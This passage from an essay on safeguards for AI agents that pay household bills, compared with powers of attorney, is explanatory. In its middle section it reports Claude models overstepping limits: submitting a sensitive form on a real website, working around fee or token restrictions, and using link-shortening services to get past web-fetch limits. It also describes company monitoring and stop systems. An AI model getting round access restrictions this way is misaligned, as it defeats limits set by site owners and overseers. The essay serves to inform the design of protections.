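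The bank could hold any first payment to a new payee, and any payment above £300, for 24 hours and send Nadia a message. If the agent makes 20 payments a month and 18 are familiar bills below £300, she would have to check only two. AP2 lets a merchant or payment provider ask the user to come back and approve a purchase, which could serve a similar purpose. As with a human attorney, the bank should hold unusual payments while letting routine ones, such as the electricity bill, go through.

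**Revocation.** If Nadia dismisses the agent in April, cancelling its mandate may not be enough, because it may have saved her card details with a shop or opened accounts she has never seen. She could end up like Margaret, who forgot to tell two of her banks. The agent should therefore pay from a separate account she can close, and a system outside the agent's control should list every service it joins. Closing the account would stop further payments from it but would not release her from the broadband contract.

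### Noticing a problem and stopping it

In autumn 2026 two AI companies published reports on unwanted behaviour by their models and ways to stop it. Both reports cover the companies' own testing and research rather than customers' bills.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have. In one category, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In another, a model worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

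Anthropic described only the cases it had identified, so there may be others. Nadia, who is abroad and has no research team, shouldn't assume she would spot every mistake her agent makes.

Her monthly limit would reduce the loss from a problem she missed, though by less than she might expect. If a fraudster gained control of the agent on 31 January and nobody noticed until 31 March, he could use the allowance for three calendar months and take £6,000. Applying the limit to any 30-day period, rather than each calendar month, would reduce this.

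In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out several layers of protection, including isolated test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system for stopping models across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if it fails.

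That is far faster than posting a deed of revocation to the OPG. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act, so a fast stop helps little if nobody notices the problem for weeks. The system also works because it connects all the relevant computing jobs inside one company. But Nadia's agent deals with a bank, several shops and an energy company, and stopping the model would not reverse a payment it had already sent.

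Stopping everything when a safeguard fails is also riskier for a household than for a research laboratory. If the register of authority went offline for a day, the bank could reasonably refuse payments to new companies, but it should probably still pay Nadia's rent.

### The objection that permissions are enough

A security engineer might object that technical permissions already do all this, and do it better. A payment system can refuse anything above £2,000, whatever the agent has misunderstood, while a limit written into a power of attorney works only if a cashier reads it. South and colleagues favour fixed, machine-readable rules because they still restrict what an agent can reach even if someone tricks it. On this view, comparing an AI agent to a relative who holds a power of attorney adds nothing useful.

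The engineer is right about spending limits, expiry dates and lists of approved payees, and powers of attorney would benefit from more of them too. A bank that can enforce a £2,000 limit on an AI agent could offer the same limit to a donor who wants her son to pay the bills but not sell her investments.

Permissions control what an agent can do, but attorneys who steal usually do it with access they legitimately hold. Miss Buckley's niece did not have to break into an account. Nadia's agent could renew a gym membership she wanted to cancel, buy two overlapping insurance policies and pay a company that had tricked its way onto her list, and each payment would pass the check if the monthly total stayed below £2,000. Writing in 2026 about models that work for long periods, OpenAI similarly calls for looking at whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

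Somebody also has to set the permissions and keep them up to date. South and colleagues propose letting a language model turn a user's plain instructions into formal rules, but accept that the user may miss a mistake when reviewing them. They also warn that instructions can become outdated as circumstances change. Restrictions may also have unforeseen gaps. In some of the cases Anthropic reported, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. *Overlaying Governance* accepts that preventing all misuse is impractical, and so asks for records that let people trace who authorised what.

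Nadia should still start with the hard limit, because it works when nobody is watching. If she has the patience for only one more precaution, she should have the bank hold payments to anyone new. That precaution has the best evidence behind it, and she would have to check two payments a month rather than twenty.
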